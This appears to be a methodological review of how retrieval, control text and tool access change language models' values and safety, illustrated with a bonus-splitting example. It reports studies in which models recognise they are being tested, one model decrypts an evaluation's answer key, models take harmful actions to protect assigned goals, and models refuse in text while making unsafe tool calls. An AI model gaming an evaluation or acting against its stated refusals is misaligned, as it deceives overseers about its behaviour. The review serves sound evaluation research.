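An interval that includes zero doesn't show that an addition is harmless. In the example, the effect of the control text could be zero or a drop of 12 percentage points. To claim that a shift is negligible, the researcher first decides what size is too small to matter, such as 0.05, then checks whether the whole 90% interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% because the test checks each limit separately at the 5% level.

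Forty scenarios are too few for this test. With a standard error of 0.032, the 90% interval extends 0.053 on each side, so the study would fail even if the measured difference were zero. If the true shift is zero, about 140 scenarios would give an 80% chance of passing.

Researchers should fix the limit for a negligible shift before anyone sees the data. Kaplan used 5 percentage points as a reference but acknowledges that he hadn't fixed it in advance. A claim of negligible shift covers only the settings tested. For example, Kaplan's model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice would have passed with reasoning on and failed badly with it off.

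### Testing many values

A questionnaire that measures Schwartz's ten values gives ten chances to find a shift. If no value has changed and the tests are independent, testing each value at the 5% level gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one false alarm.

Holm's method corrects for this by ordering the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, and testing stops at the first failure. The content effect in the worked example has a p-value of about 0.016, which would pass if this were the only test but would fail as the smallest of ten, because the threshold would then be 0.005.

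The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the shifts a study reports, rather than the chance of having any. Its standard guarantee requires tests that are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Centred value scores don't fit this requirement well, because a rise in one lowers the others, so Holm's method is safer for them. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, applies either correction to every comparison in the analysis, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

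Combining all the results into one score would avoid the correction but could hide the shift. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven tests didn't change, although two showed clear changes. When he wrote new questions for those two and retested, the drop in one shrank from about 18 percentage points to 12, as often happens when researchers select a measure because its first result was large. If writing new questions is impractical, researchers can also keep the correction small by naming one or two main values in advance.

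### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for this as mixed, and distinguishes how recognizable a test is from how strongly a model reacts once it recognizes one. If awareness affects the bare and the augmented model equally, much of its effect should cancel out when their values are compared. It may not cancel out if the added retrieval, tools or prompt change how often the model suspects a test.

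In Kaplan's experiment with examples in the prompt, the unmodified model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested on about 11 to 15% of questions. This rose to 39% with 100 correct medical answers in the prompt and 75% with 100 harmful ones. The harmful examples had no measurable effect on the model's choices, but the large difference in suspicion could have hidden an effect.

Tools add another risk, because a model may use them to get the answer key. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to solve a web-research problem by legitimate searching, then worked out which evaluation it was in and decrypted the answer key.

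A researcher can count how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested in each condition, but a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines this case with a model trained to behave differently in evaluations. Asking the model afterwards whether the scenario looked like a test also gives weak evidence, because the question may prompt the suspicion.

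Another check is to have people or other models rate how artificial each scenario looks, then see whether the most artificial ones show the largest shifts. Kaplan found almost no correlation between artificiality and shift size across 30 questions. This makes awareness of being tested a less likely explanation for his results, but all of his questions looked fairly test-like, so the ratings varied little and a correlation would have been hard to detect.

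### Scoring without knowing the condition

Information about which answers came from the augmented model can affect how a person or model scores open conversations. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. They paired sets that a judge had scored similarly without source labels, then told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a set was its own or another model's. Sets labeled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and sets labeled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them.

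The judge's explanations won't necessarily reveal such a bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels naming an expert, a person or a language model as the source changed judges' verdicts, but the judges rarely mentioned the labels in their explanations.

Before scoring, the researcher should remove condition names, file names and tool logs, and shuffle the answers from all conditions together. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines another possible leak, in which revision numbers, attempt counts and earlier scores stay in the judge's context from one call to the next. Starting each judgment in a fresh context prevents this.

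Citations are harder to handle because they reveal that the model had documents but may also be part of the answer's content. The control-text condition helps because its answers may contain citations too. The researcher can also score a sample of answers with and without their citations and compare the results.

A second judge can test the blinding by guessing which condition produced each answer. Guesses well above chance mean that the answers still contain clues, though these don't always bias the scores. In Chae and colleagues' study, a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had chosen a set of story ideas 50.7% of the time. Even so, judges that saw no labels showed no overall preference for their own sets after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

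## How retrieved text changes judgments and choices

Suppose the bonus assistant searches a collection of management articles before it divides the €9,000, and Chen's share falls from €3,000 to €2,000. The search may have found a new fact, for example that Chen received full pay while ill, or an article arguing that bonuses should reward only results. The search service may also be slanted. If the collection has ten articles on each side but the service ranks the ones that favor rewarding results higher, the model reads only one side.

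The instruction that comes with the documents can also affect the answer. A model told to answer only from the articles may ignore Chen's illness because none of them mentions it. The length of the added text alone could also change the answer, because it makes the request and the system prompt a small part of the context.

Most research relevant to these explanations comes from AI safety, where researchers compare how often a model answers harmful requests with and without retrieval. There is less direct evidence on fairness, politics and culture.

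### Harmful answers from safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with retrieved documents. For each question, a word-matching search fetched five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. The model Llama Guard 2 then classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

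Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. Eight of the eleven models changed markedly, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 1.5%.

Dangerous information in the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs can explain only some of the unsafe answers. An and colleagues used two models to check the paragraphs for harmful content, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged the same paragraph. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time after unsafe sets and 7.9% of the time after safe ones, but safe sets were so much more common that they preceded 81.8% of its unsafe answers. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 3.6% of the time without retrieval and 11.4% of the time with safe documents.

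A safe document can still contain facts that help with a harmful request. In one case, a model turned a paragraph about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, the model added harmful information that wasn't in the documents and that it hadn't given when it answered without them. An and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the models to refuse direct questions, and that it has less effect on summarizing sources because that is a different task.

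The instruction could be responsible for that change of task. The rates were nearly the same whether the prompt limited a model to the documents or also allowed it to use its own knowledge. But both prompts included an instruction to answer from documents, while the bare model had a different instruction, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the text. Even one document could change a model's behaviour substantially, and adding more tended to increase the unsafe answers. That increase could be due to the added length or to the relevant content in each extra document.

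A model can also appear safe because it is bad at using documents. Gemma-7B's rate of unsafe responses fell from 3.4% without retrieval to 2.2% with safe documents. But it also refused to answer 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, often because it wrongly concluded that they contained nothing relevant.

### Agents that search for themselves

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents that decide whether to search in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. They used five models, four of them small open ones, and compared each model without retrieval to agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. For the open models, they also tested versions altered to suppress refusals, again without retrieval. Some agents had an extra safety prompt to consider ethical problems before searching and check their answer afterwards.

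The results below are for LLaMA 3.2-3B. The bias questions come from BBQ, a test that invites stereotyped assumptions, for example about age and memory. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for less stereotyped or safer ones.

| Version | Refusals, bias questions | Bias score | Refusals, harmful requests | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 80% | 3.90 | 82% | 4.71 |
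| No retrieval, refusals suppressed | 74% | 3.68 | 58% | 3.56 |
| Wikipedia agent | 50% | 2.85 | 65% | 4.29 |
| Wikipedia agent with safety prompt | 78% | 3.21 | 75% | 4.56 |
| Web agent | 46% | 3.05 | 62% | 4.18 |
| Web agent with safety prompt | 68% | 3.28 | 79% | 4.50 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that safety declines as access to outside sources broadens. In this table, most of the decline occurs between no retrieval and Wikipedia. Web access made little further difference, and the bias score was slightly better with it than with Wikipedia. On a second set of harmful requests, LLaMA's safety score hardly changed in any of the agents. On 250 harmless prompts, the difference between the bare model and a web agent was small enough to be due to chance.

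Yu and colleagues also varied the search. An agent that retrieved one document behaved almost as badly as one that searched four times and retrieved ten documents each time. Improving the search so that it found 49.7% of the relevant documents in a separate test, up from 16.8%, didn't make the agent as safe as the bare model. They infer that the decline in safety depends little on what the documents contain.

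The experiment does not fully support that inference, because none of these agents received irrelevant text. The agents also had search tools and instructions that the bare model lacked. Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to retrieve and answer may outweigh safety instructions, which would explain why the number of documents had so little effect.

### Random, related and exact documents

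In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) varied the content of the documents directly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that a particular Wikipedia article could answer, and tested five open models on 346 of them. Each model answered with no documents, with random harmless documents, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with a set that included the answer. The researchers supplied the documents themselves, so a model couldn't look safe just because a search had missed the answer.

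The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer.

| Model | No documents | Random | On-topic | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Three other models judged separately whether the answers were harmful. Every tested model gave harmful answers most often when it had the exact answer and least often when it had random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as without documents, or less so, while Phi was slightly more harmful and Qwen clearly more. Without documents, Qwen refused one question about a chemical weapon. With on-topic documents, it first said that they lacked the information but then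 gave instructions. With random documents, it said only that the information was missing.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that a long context alone doesn't make models unsafe. Their random documents are a weak test of this, though, because many of the safe replies only pointed out that the documents had no relevant information. For example, Phi declined one question without documents because the activity was harmful, but with random documents about gardens, it declined because they didn't mention the subject. The second reply doesn't show whether the longer context had made Phi more willing to help. A better test of length would explicitly allow the model to answer from its own knowledge.

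### Where the safety studies agree

In all three studies, a model's refusals without retrieval didn't reliably predict its refusals with relevant documents. The clearest cause is new information, since retrieving exact answers raised the rate of harmful responses in every model Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested. On-topic text can also lead a model to produce harmful information it learned in training, as it did with Qwen and with some of the models An and colleagues tested.

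The studies differ on how common this second effect is. An and colleagues found large increases with safe documents in most of their models, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase in only one of five. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested newer models and deliberately removed the answer from the on-topic documents, whereas An and colleagues relied on two models to spot harmful paragraphs. The two studies also used different questions and judges, so it's hard to know which difference matters most.

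The instruction to answer from documents could explain part of the results that An and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found, but neither group tested it separately. Length is the explanation with the least support. None of the three studies isolates the effect of arguments or of a slanted search, which matter more than weapon-building instructions for a decision like the bonus.

### What refusal rates leave out

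Refusal rates measure how reliably a model avoids helping with harm, which is only a small part of its values. The manager's request is harmless, so a model should answer it whether it favours equal shares or rewards for sales. How often a model refuses questions about weapons therefore doesn't show how much it would give Chen.

Refusal rates and other measures don't always change together. In Yu and colleagues' table, the safety prompt raised the Wikipedia agent's refusal rate on bias questions to 78%, close to the bare model's 80%, but its bias score recovered only to 3.21, compared with the bare model's 3.90. The web agent refused harmful requests about as often as the model with suppressed refusals (62% and 58%), but its safety score was much higher (4.18 and 3.56).

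Whether a refusal is right can depend on the setting. An and colleagues counted legal advice as a risk, but acknowledged that answering a legal question may be appropriate if the retrieved documents are legal statutes. Judges also disagree about which answers are harmful. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, one judge flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud as harmful and another flagged 16.2%. A study of values should therefore record the reason for each refusal and use other measures for the questions the model does answer.

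### Fairness

In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) found that retrieval had the opposite effect on stereotypes from the one Yu and colleagues found. They tested Llama-3-8B on several sets of sentences and prompts that can reveal stereotypes. One sentence describes someone with experience of rescuing people in distress and leaves a gap that the model can fill with "men" or "women". They ran the tests without retrieval and then with five passages from either Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages.

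On the main set, the overall bias score fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with the web pages. It also fell on the two other sets. Nine of ten types of bias declined, while bias about social and economic status rose. The same model gave more unsafe answers with retrieval in An and colleagues' experiment, so retrieval can worsen a model's score on one measure and improve it on another.

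Parihar and Cheng think that varied outside text counteracts stereotypes. But the two very different collections lowered the score by similar amounts, so almost any added text might have done the same. One of their measures is the gap between the log probabilities of the stereotyped word and the opposite word. Suppose added text changes the probability of "men" from 60% to 45% and of "women" from 20% to 25%. The gap falls from 1.10 to 0.59, although the model still prefers "men". Testing control text would show how much of the reduction comes from the content.

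Different tasks may also explain the opposite results. Yu and colleagues had a judge rate whole answers from an agent, including refusals, while Parihar and Cheng mostly report scores built into existing bias tests. Parihar and Cheng ran each experiment once. They cite Hu and colleagues, who found that retrieval made answers less fair even after they removed biased content from the sources. Whether retrieval makes a model fairer probably depends on the documents and the measure, so neither result should be applied to decisions about staff without a direct test.

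### Political leaning

A search service affects a model's answer by choosing which documents the model reads. Whether this choice is slanted is hard to judge without a standard of balance. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compares the parties and issues in the output of four search engines and two language models with three outside benchmarks for the United States: media consumption, pre-election polls and the 2020 election results. These benchmarks can disagree. If 55% of the articles that a search returns favour a party with 50% in the polls but 60% of media consumption, the results lean towards that party when compared with the polls and against it when compared with media consumption.

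*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a design that can test how search results change a model's answers, which measuring the two side by side doesn't show. It reorders the documents returned by any search method to control their slant, then has four open models answer political and gender questions. A researcher can thus keep the model, the question and the collection the same and vary only which documents reach the model. However, the prompt requires the model to choose exactly one option, so slight leanings may look firm.

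### Cultural values

*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) deliberately retrieves text about values. It uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and turns each respondent's answers into a short summary of their values. When the model has to answer a survey question for someone from a particular region, the system finds the summaries of people with similar demographics and adds them to the prompt.

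On six regional datasets, this method matched people's answers better than asking the model directly, assigning it a role, giving it examples, or using a hybrid method. Seo and colleagues found that three summaries worked best on average, because one wasn't diverse enough and five or more added noise. Summaries with only values, and no demographics, still beat the other methods.

So retrieved descriptions of values can move a model's answers in an intended direction. But the model's task was to answer as other people would, and its improved accuracy could come entirely from better information about those people, without any change in the model's own values. To test for a value shift, a researcher could give the model the same summaries and ask it to make its own decision, such as how to divide the bonus.

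### Beliefs and actions after reading

The closest tests of how documents affect a model's positions are Geng and colleagues' experiments on accumulating context, which include the persuasion and debate results above. The researchers asked each model a question, had it debate, respond to persuasion, read or do research, and then asked the question again with all that text still in its context.

The debates and persuasion covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions on which different models tended to disagree. For reading and research, Geng and colleagues used 51 political questions on subjects such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics. For the reading, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive. For the research, it searched the web and wrote a report on the same topics.

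The model stated a belief by choosing to support or oppose a statement. To test its behaviour, it was given a task in which its choice of action or tool implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. GPT-5-mini then judged which position the action reflected. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage of behaviours that changed.

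| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
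| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

Models changed more after debate than after reading, but the questions were different, so this doesn't prove that arguing affects models more. In every model, research changed stated beliefs less than reading did. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. Most retrieval systems also supply short excerpts, so the research figures may be the better guide to their effects.

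Stated beliefs and behaviour often changed by different amounts. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated beliefs but 9.9% of its behaviours. A researcher who asked only for its opinions would have missed most of the change, although errors by the judge could account for some of the difference.

These percentages count every change, including those unrelated to the text. GPT-5 initially took the conservative side on 21.6% of the political questions. Reading conservative text raised that share by 7.2 percentage points, and reading progressive text lowered it by 1.4. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers, but the average net shift towards the text's slant was about 4.3 points. If both kinds of text count equally, about a third of the changed answers moved away from that slant. Some of these may be reactions against an argument, but others are probably random variation.

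GPT-5 started on the progressive side of most questions, so it had more room to move in the conservative direction. The difference between 7.2 and 1.4 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that conservative writing is more persuasive. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger changes, while progressive texts mostly had their effect early or not at all. Longer texts from the same author also contain more arguments, so length alone may not explain the larger changes.

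Geng and colleagues also tested whether specific passages caused the changes. For ten of the political questions, they masked the sentences in the reading that were closest in meaning to the question. After conservative reading, Grok 4 changed its position in 86.7% of cases with ten sentences masked and in 90.0% with 200 masked. Masking clearly didn't remove the effect, but these cases weren't typical, because the rate in the main experiment was only 27.2%.

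They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information in it. A book that argues for limited government may well change a model's answer on gun control without mentioning guns. But when Grok 4 read only the 50 most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, its rate was also 90.0%, so either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text alone seems to have been enough. Sentence similarity is also a rough measure of relevance, so important facts may have survived the masking.

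### A test for a social decision

The bonus request can test the effect of documents on a social decision more directly. The model states how many euros each person should get, and the main outcome is Chen's share. In each condition with documents, the model also gets six passages of about 250 words from a magazine for managers. A magazine is better than a staff handbook here because following company policy may just be part of the model's task.

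Half of the articles on bonuses argue that bonuses should reward results, and the other half argue that illness shouldn't reduce a bonus. The researcher writes the articles in pairs with the same facts, length and tone, so only the argument and its conclusion differ. The shares in the table are invented.

| Condition | Passages | Chen's mean share |
|---|---|---|
| No text | None | €2,700 |
| Control text | Six on parking, printers and invoices | €2,650 |
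| Balanced documents | Three for each position | €2,500 |
| One-sided, for results | Six for rewarding results | €1,900 |
| One-sided, for protection | Six for protecting people who were ill | €2,900 |

Comparing only the results with no text and with the articles for rewarding results would show an €800 drop in Chen's share. The control text also lowers the share, but only by €50. The balanced articles lower it by another €150, which could be because of their facts or because they draw attention to bonuses as a reward. The information test would help separate these explanations. The remaining €600 comes from replacing the balanced articles with one-sided ones.

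The €1,000 difference between the two one-sided conditions is the best measure of the effect of arguments, because the facts, options and role are the same in both. It is also the strongest evidence that the model changed how it weighs Chen's illness against results. The effect is larger in one direction here, possibly because the bare model already gives Chen close to an equal share and has little room to be more generous.

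As before, all conditions get the same instruction. To test the instruction's effect, the researcher can rerun the conditions that include documents, this time with the instruction "Answer only from the documents provided." If Chen's share then falls with the control text too, the model may be leaving out considerations that the documents don't mention. The researcher should count refusals that object to the request separately from replies stating that the documents lack the information.

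A further condition can test whether the search service favours one side. The researcher builds a collection with equal numbers of articles for each position, has the service retrieve six, and records how many favour each side. If it usually returns five articles for rewarding results and one for protection, and Chen's share falls to around €2,000, the ranking has introduced a slant that the collection doesn't have.

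The bonus should be one of many scenarios. It also helps to include a decision the articles don't mention, such as how to divide unpopular weekend shifts when one colleague is recovering from surgery. If the articles about rewarding results also make the model less considerate towards that colleague, their effect extends beyond bonuses. If only the bonus decision changes, the articles may have affected only the model's opinion about pay.

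## How tool calling changes what a model does

Suppose the manager connects the bonus assistant to the payroll system, so that it can pay out the €9,000 as well as suggest how to split it. Suppose Chen's share then drops from €2,700 to €2,200. The assistant hasn't read any articles about pay, so the cause must be something that came with the tools.

Giving a model tools can change four things at once. First, the model acts on its decision, so it pays Chen €2,700 instead of writing "Chen should receive €2,700". Second, it may have fewer options. In text, it can propose paying Chen later or asking a colleague, but a payroll system might only let it split the money equally, by sales or by hours. Third, tool outputs, such as salaries and attendance records, are added to the context between the request and the decision. Fourth, the weights may differ, because developers often train a model further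 before they give it tools.

A researcher can introduce these changes one at a time:

| Step | What the model gets | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request, with a free-text answer | Nothing (baseline) |
| 2 | A written list of options to choose from | The menu |
| 3 | The same options as tool calls | The action |
| 4 | Irrelevant tool outputs before the choice | The fuller context |
| 5 | Everything in step 4, with a model trained further to use tools | The weights |

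Most available studies take several of these steps at once. Dong and colleagues proved only that a model's text and its actions can give different value profiles, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the difference.

### The same conflict in text and through a tool

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They put a model in situations where it could protect an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The goals ranged from finishing a weekly report on time to preventing 100 deaths, and the harmful acts from delaying someone's help by ten minutes to cancelling an emergency dispatch.

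The study put 94 of these conflicts into short stories that contained all the relevant facts. For each conflict, the model had to describe its next action in a sentence ten times and call one of five tools ten times. Another language model then classified each response. The study tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, so the numbers may not hold for current models.

| Outcome | Free text | Tool call |
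|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 47.8% | 73.8% |
| Refusal | 43.9% | 13.1% |
| Neither | 8.3% | 13.1% |

A harmful action can be the right one. For example, saving 100 people would justify sending a scheduling message in a colleague's name. But the goals, harmful acts and facts were the same in both formats, so new information can't explain the rise of 26 percentage points.

Having fewer options doesn't easily explain it either. If the tools had removed the compromises available in text, the share of responses that were neither harmful nor refusals should have fallen, but it rose slightly. When the model answered the same stories by choosing between two letters, which gave it even fewer options, its probability of choosing the harmful action was only 37.5%. The list of tools could still matter in another way, because including a harmful tool may imply that the model is allowed to use it.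 Giving the model the same five options as a written list (step 2) would test this.

In another experiment, Jaipersaud and Creager gave the model 252 short conflicts and had it write a letter choosing either the harmful act or refusal before it called one of two tools. The researchers also inserted the letter themselves to see what followed each choice. The model acted harmfully about 98% of the time after the letter for the harmful act and about 3% of the time after the letter for refusal. So the tool format doesn't override a decision that is already in the context. But because the model followed the inserted letter either way, the result is better evidence that it stays consistent with the text in its context than that it has a firm preference.

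The story around a conflict had a large effect in the opposite direction. Jaipersaud and Creager measured it with the margin d, the difference between the model's scores for the two answer letters. The probability of the harmful choice is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), so a margin of 0 means 50%. Across the 94 conflicts, the best-fitting line was

margin with story = −7.53 + 1.10 × margin without story

For a conflict with a margin of 7, adding the story reduces the margin to 0.17 and the probability of the harmful choice from 99.9% to about 54%. The order of the conflicts stayed broadly similar (rank correlation 0.69). An evaluation that compares a short chat question with a detailed agent scenario therefore changes both the level of detail and the setting, and the two effects can partly cancel out.

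### Runs that never reach a decision

Jaipersaud and Creager also placed the 94 conflicts in a simulated mailbox, where the model worked over several turns. They ran each of three versions 1,880 times. When the prompt stated the facts and explained that the harmful action was the only way to protect the goal, the model took that action in 45.3% of runs. When the relevant messages were open but the model had to work out what to do, the figure was 25.4%. When it also had to find the messages, the figure was 2.8%.

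In the full mailbox, 84% of the runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal, and only about 13% ended in a refusal. The 84% is approximate, since one of the researchers checked 30 of the classifications and agreed with 25. Even so, most of the fall in harmful actions came from runs in which the model never resolved the conflict. Among the runs that did resolve it, about 18% were harmful, which is also much lower than in the one-turn tool format. These runs may not be typical, because they include only those in which the model got far enough to decide.

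The bonus assistant could likewise look considerate or inconsiderate because of which records it opens. If it never opens the record of Chen's illness, its split of the bonus is weak evidence of how it weighs illness against results. Researchers should therefore report how often an agent found the relevant facts and what it did afterwards.

### Refusals in chat and unsafe calls

Refusals offer a simple test of whether a model's text predicts its actions, even if they are only a partial measure of its values. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and extra pressure to comply. A program checked the tool calls against 20 rules covering acts such as requesting protected health data or skipping an approval.

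The table shows the results for 384 harmful requests, using the version with tools but no extra pressure.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

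The last two columns are close for every model, so a refusal in chat only weakly predicted a safe tool call. The rules flagged at most 3.4% of harmless requests, so false alarms explain little of this result.

Command R made the fewest unsafe calls, partly because it didn't use tools often. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools for 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

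The versions differed in wording as well as in the availability of tools. Only the prompts with tools asked for particular tools by name, which may have made compliance more likely. Some requests might also have succeeded on a second attempt in chat. Running each chat prompt several times would show how many of the "reversals" are ordinary variation.

Instructions also had an effect, but its size varied by model. A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced the share of chat refusals followed by an unsafe tool call from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. An instruction that encouraged tool use raised Mistral's share to 49%.

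A model can also refuse a request and act on it in the same reply. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a web address and a tool that fetches the page. When a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. Fetching a page does little harm in itself, but an assistant that handles bonuses would still pay the money if it wrote "I shouldn't decide this" while calling its payment tool.

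Whether the models called the tool depended on the request. They fetched the page for 95 to 100% of requests to summarize it, but for 8 to 90% of requests to use the same page for something harmful. To find out why, Nawal and colleagues replaced parts of the harmful requests with neutral wording. Changing what the user wanted done shifted the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, and changing the topic shifted it by 8.

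Counting only tool calls can miss harmful text. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but for another 59.5% it wrote a harmful answer without the tool. Nawal and colleagues also trained models to refuse in plain text. In the three cases where the trained model still used tools normally for harmless requests, it made fewer harmful calls, although some remained. Refusing in text and withholding a call therefore seem related, but neither is a substitute for the other.

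### Tool outputs in the context

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where the final answer is text whether or not the model uses tools. This largely removes the first two changes, the action and the narrower set of options. They gave eleven models harmful requests with an image, such as a picture of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The models could zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it before answering.

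With tools, every model's rate of failing to refuse rose on all three sets of requests, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, Claude Opus 4.7's from 20.8% to 25.5%, and GLM-5V-Turbo's from 38.7% to 51.3%.

Takehi and colleagues looked at harmful requests that a model had refused when it had no tools. With tools available, failures were close to zero when the model made no calls and rose with each additional call. The researchers suspect that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool outputs accumulate. The pattern is hard to interpret because the models chose how many calls to make. A model that is about to refuse has no reason to call a tool, so the refusal may explain the lack of calls.

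In a second test that avoids this problem, the researchers repeated the original request and image just before the final answer. The failure rate fell in every model, by 7.6% on average, which supports their explanation. However, a reminder might also increase refusals without tools, and repeating the request in that condition would show how much of the benefit is specific to tool use.

The content of the tool outputs seems to have mattered little. When zooming was the only tool, the failure rate was about 34% whether the tool enlarged part of the image or returned the original. Returning the original is much like adding control text, since it adds a tool output without new information. This result probably doesn't extend to tools that return useful facts, because retrieved documents with exact answers clearly made harmful responses more common.

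The prompt's wording also explains little of the effect. In five commercial models, tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with a short prompt and 4.2 points with a detailed one. Google's own agent version of Gemini 3 Flash failed 48.2% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version, but the two may differ in more than their tools.

Tools also changed how the models refused. With tools, 52.3% of refusals began by describing the image, compared with about 19% without them. If something similar happens in the bonus task, the assistant might open its explanation with salaries and attendance figures and give less space to Chen's illness. A researcher could repeat the manager's request just before the payment and see whether Chen's share recovers.

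### Choosing on a user's behalf

An agent can also harm others while doing what the user asked. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models acting as travel agents that could search for experiences and buy tickets. The user never mentions animal welfare. In one scenario, the user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the agent finds seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and a flamenco show.

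Each of these 13 scenarios had four versions, which differed in the prices, ratings or order of the options, and each model did every version three times. A program then checked what the agent bought. Avoiding a harmful purchase counted as a success, even if the agent bought nothing.

An agent that picked at random would succeed 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models between 19% and 40%. Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the models favour the harmful options, but they acknowledge that 65% is an awkward baseline. They deliberately made a harmful option the best match for each request, and a random agent ignores the request. An agent that followed the request closely and gave animals no weight could score near zero. Compared with that agent, even a model that scored 19% avoided some harmful options. The researchers plan to test human travel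 agents on the same requests, which would give a more useful comparison.

In a second condition, the system prompt described an ethical travel company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. Success rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average of 48, and Opus reached 94%. This shows that the models could often identify the harmful options, so ignorance doesn't explain most of their default choices. But the company's values are part of an assigned role, so the rise isn't evidence that the models' own values changed.

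The results also varied greatly by activity. Averaged over the models, the success rate was 83% when the harmful option was a dolphin swim in Hawaii and 1% when it was a marine park in Orlando. A different set of 13 scenarios could have produced very different averages.

Brazilek and colleagues discuss the gap between stated and enacted values, but they didn't ask these models what they think of bullfights or have them choose without tools. Their test therefore measures what agents do, but not whether tools caused it. A researcher could check this by listing the same seven options in a chat and asking the model which one it recommends. If it recommends the flamenco show in chat but books the bullfight as an agent, tool use has changed its choice. If it picks the bullfight both times, the choice probably comes from how the model interprets the request.

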